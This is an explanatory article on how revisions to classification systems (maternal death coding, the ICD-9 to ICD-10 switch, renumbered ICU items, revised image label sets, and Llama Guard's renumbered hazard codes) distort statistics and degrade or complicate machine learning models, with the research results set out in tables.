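In one example, they assume that certificates without a checkbox capture 60% of genuine maternal deaths and that 10% of the deaths recorded as maternal are false. With the checkbox, the figures are 80% and 35%. For 2017 this gives

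$$12.8 \times \frac{0.90}{0.60} = 19.2 \qquad\qquad 23.5 \times \frac{0.65}{0.80} = 19.1$$

The two corrected rates agree almost exactly, so the low and high figures could both be distortions of a true rate near 19. But the agreement depends on the error rates, which Rossen and colleagues chose from a wide range of published values. If half of the deaths recorded with the checkbox were false positives, as the Texas review found, the second corrected rate would be 14.7.

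The trend could therefore have been nearly flat even if the old rate of about 10 was far too low. Correcting the 1999 figure of 10.3 with the same error rates gives about 15.5. This matters for comparisons with other countries, which depend on the level of the rate as well as its trend.

The coding rules cannot explain everything that has happened since. HealthDay reports another sharp increase in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Every state had the checkbox by then, and NCHS had been using its new rule for three years.

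## Sepsis prediction models before and after the diagnosis code change

The October 2015 switch to ICD-10-CM changed the inputs to any hospital model that read diagnosis codes. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Shift Happens* reports that Samuel Finlayson of Harvard Medical School and colleagues included the switch in a list of many ways that changing data can undermine a medical algorithm.

*AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues, 2022) measured the harm most clearly. The team, from MIT and the health news site STAT, studied models that predict sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill. One model was useful before the diagnosis codes changed but barely better than guessing a few years later.

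### How the study worked

The team used MIMIC-IV, a public database of intensive care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. After exclusions, the data covered about 50,000 patients from 2008 to 2019. Each model received 24 hours of a patient's data and predicted whether sepsis would begin six hours later. For patients who never developed sepsis, the team chose a random prediction time.

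Epic Systems and Dascena sell sepsis prediction tools but do not publish the models, so the team built replicas from the published lists of inputs. The Dascena replica used age and six vital signs, such as heart rate and temperature. The Epic replica used more than 40 inputs, including laboratory results, drugs and nine long-term conditions. The team identified these conditions from diagnosis codes.

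Each list of inputs went into two types of model. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A recurrent neural network processes the data hour by hour and can learn how inputs interact, for example that a fast heartbeat means something different in a patient with heart failure.

The team trained the models on patients from 2008 to 2010. It tested them on other patients from those years and on all patients from three later periods. It then retrained the Epic replica without the nine conditions to see how much the codes mattered.

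The scores are AUCs (areas under the curve). An AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Mayo Clinic Platform's *lessons learned from misaligned algorithms* (2022) reports that Epic had advertised 0.76 to 0.83 for its real product. An outside evaluation described in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* found that the product sorted patients correctly 63% of the time.

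### The results

For the first column, the team randomly split patients from all years between training and testing. The other columns show models trained only on data from 2008 to 2010.

| Model | All years mixed | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic replica, network, with codes | 0.787 | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic replica, network, without codes | 0.783 | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
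| Epic replica, regression, with codes | 0.724 | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Epic replica, regression, without codes | 0.669 | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Dascena replica, network | 0.764 | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
| Dascena replica, regression | 0.731 | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the network with diagnosis codes would have given the patient with sepsis the higher risk score 72.9% of the time at first, but only 52.5% by the last period, close to the 50% expected by chance. The same network without the codes fell only from 71.6% to 67.1%.

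The codes had hardly been worth the risk. With all years mixed, they raised the network's AUC by 0.004.

### How much of the decline the codes explain

The timing suggests that the codes caused the drop. The network with codes lost 0.145 between 2011–2013 and 2014–2016, the period that contains the switch, while none of the other five models lost more than 0.022.

The codes do not explain the general decline, however. Logistic regression on the Epic inputs lost 0.080 with the codes and 0.082 without them. Most of that loss came in the last period, when all six models got worse, including the Dascena replicas, which never used diagnosis codes. For the network, the codes account for roughly 0.16 of the 0.204 fall. Each figure is an average of three training runs, and the team did not report how much the runs differed, so small gaps in the table may be due to chance, though a gap of 0.16 is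 much less likely to be.

Part of the remaining decline may come from a change in how staff tested for infection. The study used the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires worsening organ function around the time doctors suspect an infection. The team inferred this suspicion from orders for both antibiotics and a microbiology sample. If staff take the sample later, the patient's recorded sepsis can begin later too, even if the illness is the same.

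By 2017–2019, staff were taking fewer samples in the first ten hours of a stay, and the average recorded sepsis onset had moved from 9 to 12 hours after admission. Screening samples for MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, had fallen by 86% since 2008–2010. Antibiotic use had changed little. Clinicians told the team that the hospital's acquisitions and partnerships might have changed its mix of patients and, in turn, its testing habits.

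So the labels the models had to predict also changed, even though the team applied the same definition of sepsis to every year. Medical experts have revised that definition twice since 1991, and *Assessing the effects of data drift on the performance of machine learning* (Rahmani, Thapa and colleagues, 2022) simulated such a change to the labels with Dascena's data.

More formal methods can divide a drop in performance among its causes. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh et al., 2023) estimates how a model would perform if only some parts of the data had changed, then averages each part's contribution over all the combinations. It does this by reweighting old records to resemble the new ones. That requires every value in the new data to have been possible in the old data, and reweighting records from 2009 cannot add ICD-10-CM codes to them. When a revision introduces new codes, removing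 the codes and retraining is a cruder but workable test.

### Why the network collapsed and the regression did not

Something about the new codes probably made the network's predictions worse, beyond the loss of information from the old codes. The old codes had added only 0.013 to the network's AUC in 2008–2010, so losing them should have left it close to the version without codes. In 2017–2019, its AUC was 0.146 below that version's.

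The team's list of inputs gives only ICD-10 codes for diabetes, hypertension, heart failure, chronic lung disease and chronic kidney disease. If the list is complete, those five inputs were zero for every patient in the training data and began to take nonzero values in October 2015. The ICD-9 codes for the other four conditions, such as obesity and HIV, stopped appearing in new records at the same time.

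Logistic regression tolerates both changes fairly well. An input that is always zero has no effect on any training prediction, so nothing in training makes its weight large. When the input later becomes 1, the score barely changes. When a code from the training data is no longer used, the scores of patients who would have had it no longer include its weight, but their other inputs count as before.

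The network sent the conditions through a separate branch that used batch normalisation, a common step that puts values on a similar scale:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance in the training data, and $\varepsilon$ is a constant, often 0.00001, that prevents division by zero. For a condition that 30% of training patients have, a 1 becomes about 1.5. For a condition that no training patient has, the mean and variance are both zero, and a 1 becomes about 316. A single diabetes code could then outweigh the patient's blood pressure and temperature.

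This would explain why having the codes was worse than having none, but Yang, Karstens and colleagues do not offer this explanation. It works only if the network normalised its inputs as well as the values inside its layers.

The score for 2014–2016 fits the idea that the new codes threw off the network's scores. The switch came after 21 of those 36 months. If admissions were spread evenly, then in 34% of pairs both patients came before the switch, in 17% both came after, and in 49% there was one from each side. Suppose the network ranked the first group as well as it had in 2011–2013 and the second as badly as it did in 2017–2019. If scores from the two sides were not comparable at all, it would get about half of the mixed pairs right:

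$$0.34 \times 0.723 + 0.17 \times 0.525 + 0.49 \times 0.5 \approx 0.58$$

The measured AUC was 0.578. If scores had stayed comparable across the switch, the expected AUC would be nearer 0.64. This calculation is rough, and the close match is partly luck.

AUC can miss a shift in a model's scores. If a revision raised or lowered every score by the same amount, the AUC within each period would not change, but a hospital that sends an alert above a fixed score would get far more or far fewer alerts. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, mention a nine-year study of kidney injury models that mostly kept their ability to rank patients while their predicted probabilities became less accurate. The regression's steady AUC across the switch therefore doesn't guarantee that its alerts would have stayed useful.

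### What the replicas cannot show about the real products

The study included patients from only one hospital and did not test the commercial models. The researchers could not find the exact codes behind all of Epic's conditions, and a vendor that listed both versions of every code might have avoided most of the collapse. The researchers also did not apply a crosswalk to the new codes or retrain the models after 2010, though a hospital could have done either.

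According to the University of Michigan, the real Epic model was developed using cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and hospitals bill in different ways. A code revision could therefore have affected the labels the model learned from as well as its inputs. Epic began developing a new version in February 2021 and has since changed the model, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022).

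### When a hospital renumbered heart rate

The same Boston hospital had been through an earlier revision in 2008, when it replaced its intensive care record system, CareVue, with MetaVision. Every measurement got a new item number, and heart rate went from 211 to 220045. Because the measurement itself hadn't changed, a crosswalk with one row would have preserved its meaning, which isn't true of most diagnosis codes.

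Nestor and colleagues tested what happens without the crosswalk. They used 181 laboratory and bedside measurements from 21,877 intensive care stays to predict which patients would die in intensive care. For each year from 2003, they trained models on all earlier years and tested them on that year. As model inputs, they compared the raw item numbers with 68 clinical concepts that experts had defined by hand. One concept combined both item numbers for heart rate, and another combined three ways of measuring blood sugar.

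| Model | Largest fall in AUC, raw items | Largest fall in AUC, clinical concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a recurrent network that tracks missing values) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Performance fell most for the random forest, which combines many decision trees. Each tree splits patients using tests such as whether item 211 is above 110. Once item 211 is empty for everybody, every patient gets the same result, and the test no longer separates the sick from the well. Performance fell least for logistic regression, as it had in the sepsis study on the Epic inputs with codes, but logistic regression had the lowest average AUC on raw items, at 0.64.

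Yearly retraining did not quickly restore the models' performance, because the training data still came mostly from the old system. Only GRU-D began to recover, after about two years of new data. Automatic substitutes for the experts' work had mixed results. Grouping items by the medical terms in their descriptions helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but not the random forest or the LSTM. Compressing the inputs with a standard statistical method worked less well than using the raw items.

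The clinical concepts also performed better overall, with the random forest averaging an AUC of 0.85 on them and 0.76 on raw items. The drawback is the labour involved, since the experts wrote their groups for this database and another hospital would have to write its own.

### How random splits hide a revision

Most developers would not have predicted any of these failures, because they usually split their patients at random into a training set and a test set. When the data span a revision, both sets contain both versions of the codes, so the model is tested on the new codes after training on them. In real use, a model built before the revision is applied to the new codes without having been trained on them.

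This is why the sepsis network scored 0.787 with all years mixed. Nestor and colleagues found the same problem with the random forest. Its AUC on raw items was 0.82 with a random split but averaged 0.76 on future years. With clinical concepts, the AUC was 0.86 with a random split and 0.85 on future years.

Random splits can also make codes look more useful than they are. When the sepsis study mixed all years, adding the codes raised the regression's AUC from 0.669 to 0.724 but barely improved the network. The codes may have helped partly by indicating the date, since an ICD-10-CM code shows that a patient came after September 2015 and the timing of recorded sepsis had changed over the years. A model deployed before the switch could not have learned to use the codes this way.

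Testing by date is still unusual. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, checked the 23 papers from a 2022 conference on machine learning for health and found that none had taken time into account. One reason is that medical databases hide or blur real dates to protect patients' privacy. Nestor and colleagues needed a special agreement to learn the real years in the database they used, because the public version shifts each patient's dates by a random amount, to somewhere between 2100 and 2200. MIMIC-IV gives a three-year range for each patient. That is enough to separate 2011 from 2018, but a range of 2014 to 2016 doesn't show whether a patient's records date from before or after October 2015.

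### Models that came through the switch

Other models performed almost as well after the switch as before it. Wheless, Baker and colleagues (2020), in *Development of Phenotyping Algorithms for the Identification of Organ Transplant Recipients*, built models to find transplant patients in Vanderbilt's records and checked them against 1,350 patient charts. A model's F-score, which has a maximum of 1, is high only if the model finds most of the true recipients and most of the patients it flags are recipients. One of their models scored 0.92 before the switch and 0.89 after it.

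The paper dates the switch to 1 October 2014, a year too early, so its "after" group includes a year in which doctors still used ICD-9-CM. This could hide some of the drop. Unlike the sepsis network, the model was trained on data from both periods, and its inputs included transplant codes from both versions, procedure codes from a separate billing system and a total count of all transplant codes. The paper shows that a model prepared for both versions can work on both, but it gives little evidence of how a model would perform if it hadn't been updated for the new codes.

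Mortality models rebuilt for the new codes also did well. In *An administrative data merging solution for dealing with missing data*, the ICD-10 version had an AUC of 0.788 and the ICD-9-CM version 0.784. In *ICD-10 coding algorithms for defining comorbidities of acute myocardial infarction*, models of death after a heart attack scored between 0.81 and 0.83 with either version. The new codes evidently carry as much information about the risk of death as the old ones, so the problem in Boston came from using new codes with a model that had not been trained on them.

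Preparing a model for both versions of the diagnosis codes can take a lot of manual checking. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' suicide prevention programme, REACH VET, has its own lists of diagnosis codes. *High dimensional predictions of suicide risk in 4.2 million US Veterans* built on those lists and reconciled the two versions by charting how often doctors used the codes over time, since a bad match would show up as a jump. A suicide risk model's age alone need not make it unreliable. Walker, Shortreed and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Models on Contemporary Data*, tested published models on newer records and found that they performed about as well as before for suicide attempts and slightly worse for suicide deaths.

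Mapping both versions to common categories doesn't always remove the break, though. In 2025, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues studied 239,246 admissions to the Boston hospital in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*. They converted all diagnosis and procedure codes to broad shared chapters, trained a separate model to predict deaths in hospital for each year from 2008 to 2019, and tested every model on every year. The models generally did best on years from the same side of the switch as their training year.

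Even with the codes converted, codes from the circulatory disease chapter became less common in the records, while codes from a chapter for vague symptoms and from several groups of procedures became more common. Ellis and colleagues had found no large jumps in the frequency of the WHO chapters, but they used insurance claims from people under 65 and did not study procedure codes.

Some of the pattern could be ordinary drift, since a model often does better on neighbouring years than on distant ones. The dates are also uncertain by up to a year, and the break appeared around 2014 instead of 2015. Fernández-Narro and colleagues warn that their method of assigning years may have made the break look sharper than it was, but they reached the same main conclusions when they repeated the analysis with the original three-year groups. Like the sepsis replicas, these were research models, and the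 study did not follow a model in clinical use through the switch.

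## Retraining when the old data carry the old labels

The sepsis and mortality models used the revised codes as inputs. When a revision instead changes the labels a model must predict, its developers have a large archive labelled under the old version and few or no examples labelled under the new one. They can pay people to relabel the archive, or leave it as it is and spend the same money labelling new data. Lin and colleagues compared these choices for images, and Liu and Nguyen trained a single model on clinical notes coded under both ICD-9-CM and ICD-10-CM.

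### Label new images or relabel the old ones

The maintainers of Argoverse, a collection of driving data, labelled new recordings when they revised its classes, while Mapillary relabelled its existing street scenes. Mapillary's *Upgrading to Vistas 2.0* (2021) describes 124 categories in place of 66 for the same 25,000 images, with the old labels included in the download. Lin and colleagues scored models on 116 of the 124 categories.

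The benchmark has two periods. In the first, a model learns from images with coarse labels. In the second, the categories change, and the developers can label only a fixed number of images with the new ones.

| Dataset | Old classes | New classes | Images per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photos of objects and animals) | 20 | 100 | 10,000 |
| iNaturalist (photos of living things) | 123 orders | 810 species | 50,000 |
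| Mapillary (street scenes) | 66 | 116 | 2,500 |

Mapillary's revision is real. For the other two datasets, Lin and colleagues simulated one by hiding the fine labels during the first period.

When a model learned its new classes only from the newly labelled images, the choice made little difference. On CIFAR-100, labelling new images gave an accuracy of 65.8% and relabelling old ones gave 65.3%. The gap on iNaturalist was larger, at 73.6% against 71.3%. The main advantage of labelling new images is that the developers end up with twice as many, since the archive is still there with its old labels. On iNaturalist, each further use of the archive brought the model closer to what full relabelling would achieve:

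| Method | Accuracy on 810 species |
|---|---|
| Train a fresh model on the new photos | 65.69% |
| Fine-tune the old model on the new photos | 73.64% |
| Also train on the old photos with their old labels | 82.98% |
| Also use the relation between old and new labels | 84.34% |
| Relabel all the old photos as well | 84.51% |

These figures average accuracy across species, so a rare beetle counts as much as a common bird. The paper's introduction gives the first figure as 65.40%, but its results table lists that number for CIFAR-100.

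### Starting from the old model

Fine-tuning means continuing to train the old model on the new labels instead of training a fresh model from random settings. Some of its eight-point advantage on iNaturalist could come from the old photos, which weren't used to train the fresh model. But fine-tuning also helped when the developers relabelled the old photos and used the same 50,000 throughout. The fine-tuned model then scored 71.3%, and a fresh model scored 65.8%.

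Lin and colleagues suggest that learning broad categories first makes the finer ones easier to learn, though on CIFAR-100 fine-tuning gained less than half a point. The benefit also depends on retraining the whole model. When the researchers kept the old model's internal features fixed and trained only a new final layer, accuracy on iNaturalist fell to 50.8%, evidently because features learned for broad categories aren't enough to distinguish finer ones.

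### How an old label can veto a wrong guess

The simplest way to use the archive is to give the model two sets of outputs, one for orders and one for species, that share the rest of the network. The old photos train the order outputs and improve the shared part. This method, called joint training, produced the 82.98%. It doesn't require knowing which species belongs to which order.

That knowledge allows two further methods. Suppose an archive photo has the old label "owl", and the new model thinks there is a 50% chance that it shows a hawk, 30% that it shows a barn owl and 20% that it shows a snowy owl. The model can calculate the probability of the old label i by adding up the new classes j that belong to it:

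$$P(i \mid x) = \sum_{j \text{ in } i} P(j \mid x)$$

Here the owls add up to 50%, and training pushes that total towards 100%. Lin and colleagues call this learning with partial labels.

The other method starts with self-training, in which one model predicts the species in the archive photos and another is trained on the predictions. Many predictions are wrong, and the old labels can rule out some of them. Filtering discards the owl photo because the top prediction was a hawk. Conditioning keeps the photo, sets the hawk's probability to zero and rescales the rest, so the barn owl rises to 60% and becomes the photo's new label. The new label may still be the wrong species of owl.

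The veto made a large difference on iNaturalist. With fine-tuning and no other use of the old labels, self-training scored 75.2% with every guess accepted, 79.9% with filtering and 84.2% with conditioning. Adding unchecked guesses to joint training reduced its accuracy from 83.0% to 78.2%. The 84.34% in the table comes from combining conditioning with the summing method.

Lin and colleagues describe full relabelling as an upper bound, but other methods can exceed it because their fully relabelled model did not use the hierarchy. In a version of the experiment with four periods (order, family, genus and species), the best method scored 85.3% and full relabelling 84.6%. The old labels were a weaker substitute for new ones when data were scarce. With only 1,000 CIFAR-100 images per period, the best method scored 38.9% and full relabelling 42.3%.

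*Knowledge Distillation for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) applies a similar veto when combining street-scene datasets. A model trained on one dataset guesses labels for another, and a prepared mapping between the two label sets restricts its guesses.

### Why merges weaken the method

Mapillary published no mapping between the old and new classes, so Lin and colleagues built one from the images, which had both sets of labels. They gave each new class a parent, the old class that covered most of the new class's pixels.

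The Mapillary scores below are mean intersection over union. A class's intersection over union is the number of pixels that both the model and the annotators assign to that class, divided by the number that either assigns to it. The mean gives every class equal weight.

| Method | 2,500 images per period | 9,000 images per period |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel old images and fine-tune | 29.05 | 35.01 |
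| Label new images and fine-tune | 30.39 | 34.08 |
| Add old images, with separate outputs for old labels | 31.05 | 35.40 |
| Add old images, with new classes summed into old ones | 31.04 | 35.04 |
| Summing plus filtered guesses | 31.41 | 36.12 |
| Relabel everything | 31.73 | 36.20 |

Summing did no better than separate outputs (31.04 against 31.05), even though it uses the relation between versions. Lin and colleagues think this is because Mapillary merged some classes and split others. Summing requires each new class to have a single parent, but "special-subject" has two, "child" and "police-officer". If the majority rule makes "child" the parent, the sum for "police-officer" leaves out "special-subject". Training on an old police-officer label would then push the model away from the correct class.

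To prevent this, the researchers ignored pixels whose old label disagreed with the chosen parent, about 0.3% of the total. But this also discarded information about merged objects that the model could have learned from the old labels. Separate outputs avoid the problem because they assume no relation between the two sets of classes.

Merges may not be the whole explanation. The affected pixels are few, although they could matter for rare classes, which count as much in the score as common ones such as roads. Lin and colleagues also found that the new annotations were of higher quality, so some old labels may have been wrong for reasons unrelated to the categories. They ran each Mapillary experiment only once, which makes small differences hard to interpret. They also needed new labels for the old images to find the conflicting pixels, and developers who had labelled only new images wouldn't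 have those.

Another way to handle merges is to represent each label as a sum of smaller classes. Bevandić, Oršić and colleagues (2022) used this approach in *Weakly supervised training of universal visual concepts for multi-domain semantic segmentation* to combine datasets that group vehicles differently. One dataset calls a pickup a truck, another a car and a third a van. Their method divides the labels into the smallest classes needed to describe every dataset, in this case car, van, pickup and truck. The first dataset's "truck" label then means truck plus pickup.

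The same approach would work for two versions of one category system. A model could keep "child" and "police-officer" as separate internal classes and add them together to get "special-subject". It could also handle a changed boundary, such as driveways no longer counting as "sidewalk", by making driveways an internal class that belongs to a different label in each version. Someone has to work out these internal classes first, which requires knowing exactly how the old and new categories overlap.

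### Does the advice to label new data hold up?

Lin and colleagues conclude that developers should always label new data rather than relabel old data. They assume that relabelling an old image costs as much as labelling a new one, and argue that most curators relabel from scratch to avoid carrying over old mistakes. But old labels can make relabelling easier, because an annotator who knows that a photo shows an owl has far fewer species to choose from. Images that contain only unchanged categories may not need relabelling at all, and Mapillary's revision refined only 10 of the 66 old classes.

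On iNaturalist, developers who had already labelled the new photos would gain only 0.17 percentage points by relabelling the archive too, so even free relabelling would hardly help. With 1,000 CIFAR-100 images per period, they would gain 3.4 points, so cheap relabelling could be worthwhile for a small archive. On Mapillary, with 9,000 images per period, relabelling old images beat labelling new ones, but it no longer did once the researchers also trained on the archive's old labels.

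The benchmark also leaves out the effort of collecting new images. This is reasonable for a fleet of cars that records constantly, or for a hospital whose coders apply the new codes to every new patient, but not when the purpose is to describe the past. For example, statisticians who wanted the deaths of 1996 in ICD-10 categories had to recode the old certificates, because they could not collect new data for that year.

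Another assumption is that the inputs stay the same. Lin and colleagues drew both periods from the same collection, so the old and new images looked alike. If the inputs had changed, labelling new data would probably be more worthwhile, because new images resemble the ones the model will see in use. The archive would also be less helpful. The label "owl" would still rule out hawks, but a model trained on new photos would be worse at guessing which kind of owl an old photo shows.

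Summing can also fail when annotators haven't yet labelled examples of every new class. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Arbor*, give the example of container ships and bulk carriers, which are both cargo ships. Suppose annotators have labelled some container ships under the new version but no bulk carriers. An old picture of a bulk carrier has only the label "cargo ship", and the sum for that label is the same whichever type the model predicts. Of the two types, the model has learned to recognise only container ships, so it classifies the bulk carrier as one.

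To measure this, Mohammad and Younis gave 90% of images only coarse labels and left one class in each group without any fine labels, so the right answer for images from that class was the coarse label. On datasets of cars, birds and aircraft, seven standard classifiers gave that answer at most 17% of the time. Arbor, which adds an "unknown type" output to each affected group, did so 76% to 85% of the time, but it also returns the coarse label more often for classes it has learned. The problem of classes without fine labels is likely to be worst soon after a revision, when many rare new categories have no examples.

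Category systems can also gain fine categories before coarse ones. Wang, Twardowski and colleagues (2026), in *Online Continual Learning with Dynamic Label Hierarchies*, point out that biologists may discover a species long before they establish its family, and that volunteers label animals at whatever level they can recognise. They tested models on labels that arrived at any level while the hierarchy was still growing. Five training methods designed to exploit a hierarchy ranged from slightly better than ordinary training to worse. The researchers think that adding an intermediate category abruptly changes which classes the methods treat as closely related.

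### When the old data are gone

Some developers can't keep their old training data, for example because of privacy rules. *CLEO* (Muralidhara, Bukhari and colleagues, 2024) studies category revisions under this restriction. Training without the old images can make the new model worse at recognizing the old classes. A common remedy, distillation, trains the new model to reproduce the old model's outputs while it learns the new classes.

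After a split, plain distillation penalises correct answers, because the old model calls a bicycle a "vehicle" and the new model should call it a "bicycle". Muralidhara and colleagues therefore compare the old model's probability for "vehicle" with the sum of the new model's probabilities for "vehicle" and "bicycle". On Cityscapes, another street-scene dataset, their method scored 39.3, compared with 28.9 for the best earlier method and 55.6 for a model trained on all the data at once.

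On Mapillary, the method scored 21.4 when the model learned all the new classes in one step, compared with 25.5 for training on everything at once. An earlier method that assumes new classes come only from the unlabelled background scored 21.3. When the researchers split ten old classes one after another, the score fell to 6.5, even though the final categories were the same. Developers without an archive should therefore probably save up small revisions and apply them together. The researchers left merges for future work.

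Fine-tuning on only a few new examples can also make a model worse at classes that the revision didn't change. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift*, simulated splits, merges and boundary moves on four image collections. They fine-tuned a model on four examples of each changed class, then scored it separately on images whose labels had changed and images whose labels had not.

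| Update | Accuracy where labels changed | Accuracy where labels stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on 4 examples per changed class | 84.7% | 80.1% |
| Fine-tune on 16 examples per changed class | 90.1% | 74.2% |
| Selective update on 4 examples per changed class | 88.9% | 93.4% |

Before any update, the model scored 94.2% on the images whose labels stayed the same. Fine-tuning on more examples of the changed classes made the model better at those classes but worse at the others. The researchers' own method, the selective update, estimates which images the revision affects and changes the model mainly for those. In Lin and colleagues' benchmark, the newly labelled images covered all the classes, which probably kept the model from getting worse at the unchanged ones.

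Lamaakal and colleagues also tried an update that needed no training. Their model matches images to written descriptions of the classes, so they replaced the old descriptions with new ones. Average accuracy across five kinds of revision rose from 63.4% to 73.0%, a gain more than half as large as that from fine-tuning on four examples. The gap between the two methods was largest for boundary moves, where the class names stay the same and only the dividing line between classes changes.

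### A clinical model that reads code descriptions

Liu and Nguyen used written descriptions to combine two versions of the diagnosis codes. Most models that assign codes to hospital notes have a fixed output for each code. The output for an ICD-10-CM code is trained on notes that coders have labelled under ICD-10-CM, so older notes can't be used to train it unless someone converts their codes. Losing the older notes matters most for rare codes. In MIMIC-IV, the Boston database from the sepsis study, 18,143 of the 26,085 ICD-10 codes appear fewer than ten times.

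Their model contains two text encoders. One processes the clinical note, and the other converts a code's official description into a vector. The model uses the vector to find the relevant words in the note, then estimates the probability that the code applies. Because every code goes through the same network, training on an old code can help the model learn a new one. Notes with the ICD-9-CM code for "injury to renal artery", for instance, could help it learn which phrases matter for "laceration of right renal artery" in ICD-10-CM.

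Each training batch uses codes from only one version. If a batch mixed versions, the model would presumably treat every ICD-10-CM code as a wrong answer for a note that had only ICD-9-CM codes.

The researchers had 122,278 notes with ICD-10 codes and added two sets totalling about 262,000 notes with ICD-9 codes. They split each set into training, validation and test notes. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100. Micro F1 pools all the decisions, so common codes dominate it, while macro F1 gives every code equal weight.

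| ICD-10 codes tested | Score | Trained on ICD-10 notes only | With ICD-9 notes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,143 rare codes | Micro F1 | 8.4 | 10.7 |
| 7,942 frequent codes | Micro F1 | 57.5 | 58.0 |
| 7,942 frequent codes | Macro F1 | 27.9 | 29.9 |
| All 26,085 codes | Macro F1 | 10.2 | 11.2 |

The gain on rare codes is 27% in relative terms, but the result is still poor. If the model assigned as many wrong codes as it missed correct ones, a score of 10.7 would mean that about nine in ten of the rare codes it assigned were wrong. It might suggest codes for a human coder to check, but it couldn't replace the coder. The rare-code figures come from a smaller version of the model, so a larger one might do better.

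Using code descriptions may have helped the model more than adding old records did. An earlier model that processed notes similarly but had fixed outputs scored a macro F1 of 20.3 on the frequent codes. Liu and Nguyen's model scored 27.9 before they added any ICD-9 notes, although the two models also differed in other ways, such as the set of codes used in training.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining gain came from the old codes themselves. Adding the ICD-9 notes roughly tripled the amount of clinical text, which could help a model even if the codes were uninformative. The researchers also didn't convert the old codes with the official mappings and train on the result. They suggest that the benefit comes from shared clinical meaning, since only about a quarter of the old codes have an exact match.

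In both experiments, an old label is partial evidence about the new one, and its strength depends on how the model represents the relation between versions. Lin and colleagues supply a table of which new class belongs to which old one, so an old label can rule out a new class completely. Liu and Nguyen's model relies on the wording of the codes, so an old code can only make a new one seem more or less likely. Using the wording requires no such table and doesn't force the codes into a tree, which is useful for diagnosis codes because one old code can correspond to several new ones and vice versa.

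But a short description doesn't fully define a code. A model that reads only titles would treat the two codes for "other specified bacterial diseases" as identical, although they cover different conditions. Longer definitions might help, and some content moderation models already read an entire written policy.

All the notes came from the same Boston hospital. The two sources of ICD-9 notes cover overlapping years, so some records may appear in both, which could inflate the model's ICD-9 scores. The ICD-10 results are safer, since the researchers found only seven patients with notes under both versions, and only one was in the ICD-10 test set. In principle, the model could use a code from the next yearly update as soon as its description was published, but Liu and Nguyen report no separate test on codes introduced after training.

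## Renumbered hazard categories in Llama Guard and MLCommons benchmarks

Llama Guard is Meta's family of guard models, which classify the prompts or outputs of another AI system, or users' posts, against a list of prohibited categories. When Meta upgraded Llama Guard, the old category codes kept appearing, but most of them now meant something else. By contrast, when American doctors stopped using an old diagnosis code, a model that relied on it lost an input.

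### What a guard model returns

According to Meta's *Llama Guard 2*, a request to the model contains a numbered list of categories, the conversation and an instruction to assess the last message. The first line of the model's reply is "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories, such as "S1,S2". The reply doesn't include the categories' names, so the software that receives it needs its own table of what the codes mean.

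That software might block the message, send it to human reviewers or add it to a daily count. Cloudflare, which handles internet traffic for other firms, sells a filter built on Llama Guard 3. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, customers can set each code to Flag, Ignore or Block, separately for prompts and responses, and the codes also appear in their logs.

If a customer has set any category to Block and the guard model doesn't return a response, the filter blocks the request. This safeguard would not help a customer who misunderstood a code, because the guard model would still return a response as normal.

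### How version 3 changed the meaning of seven codes

The table compares the categories for Llama Guard 2 with those that Meta lists for Llama Guard 3.

| Code | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Violent crimes | Violent crimes | Yes |
| S2 | Non-violent crimes | Non-violent crimes | Yes |
| S3 | Sex crimes | Sex crimes | Yes |
| S4 | Child exploitation | Child exploitation | Yes |
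| S5 | Specialized advice | Defamation | No |
| S6 | Privacy | Specialized advice | No |
| S7 | Intellectual property | Privacy | No |
| S8 | Indiscriminate weapons | Intellectual property | No |
| S9 | Hate | Indiscriminate weapons | No |
| S10 | Self-harm | Hate | No |
| S11 | Sexual content | Self-harm | No |
| S12 | Not used | Sexual content | New code |
| S13 | Not used | Elections | New code |
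| S14 | Not used | Code interpreter abuse | New code |

Meta inserted defamation at S5, which moved every later category down by one. Seven of the 11 old codes changed meaning, but all 11 are still valid, so a program written for version 2 can look up S9 and get its old meaning, "hate", without raising an error.

Converting codes between the two versions is unusually simple because Meta uses essentially the same definitions for the 11 older categories in both. S1 to S4 keep their codes, and every other old code goes up by one. As with the Boston hospital's new item number for heart rate, a short lookup table preserves the meaning. But the table works only if the operator knows which version produced each record, because an S9 in a log could mean either hate or weapons.

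Putting defamation at the end of the list would have avoided the problem. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* says the model's categories follow a list of 13 hazards from MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, and include one that Meta added for code interpreter abuse. But MLCommons' 2024 paper lists defamation second to last, so following its list did not require Meta to put defamation fifth.

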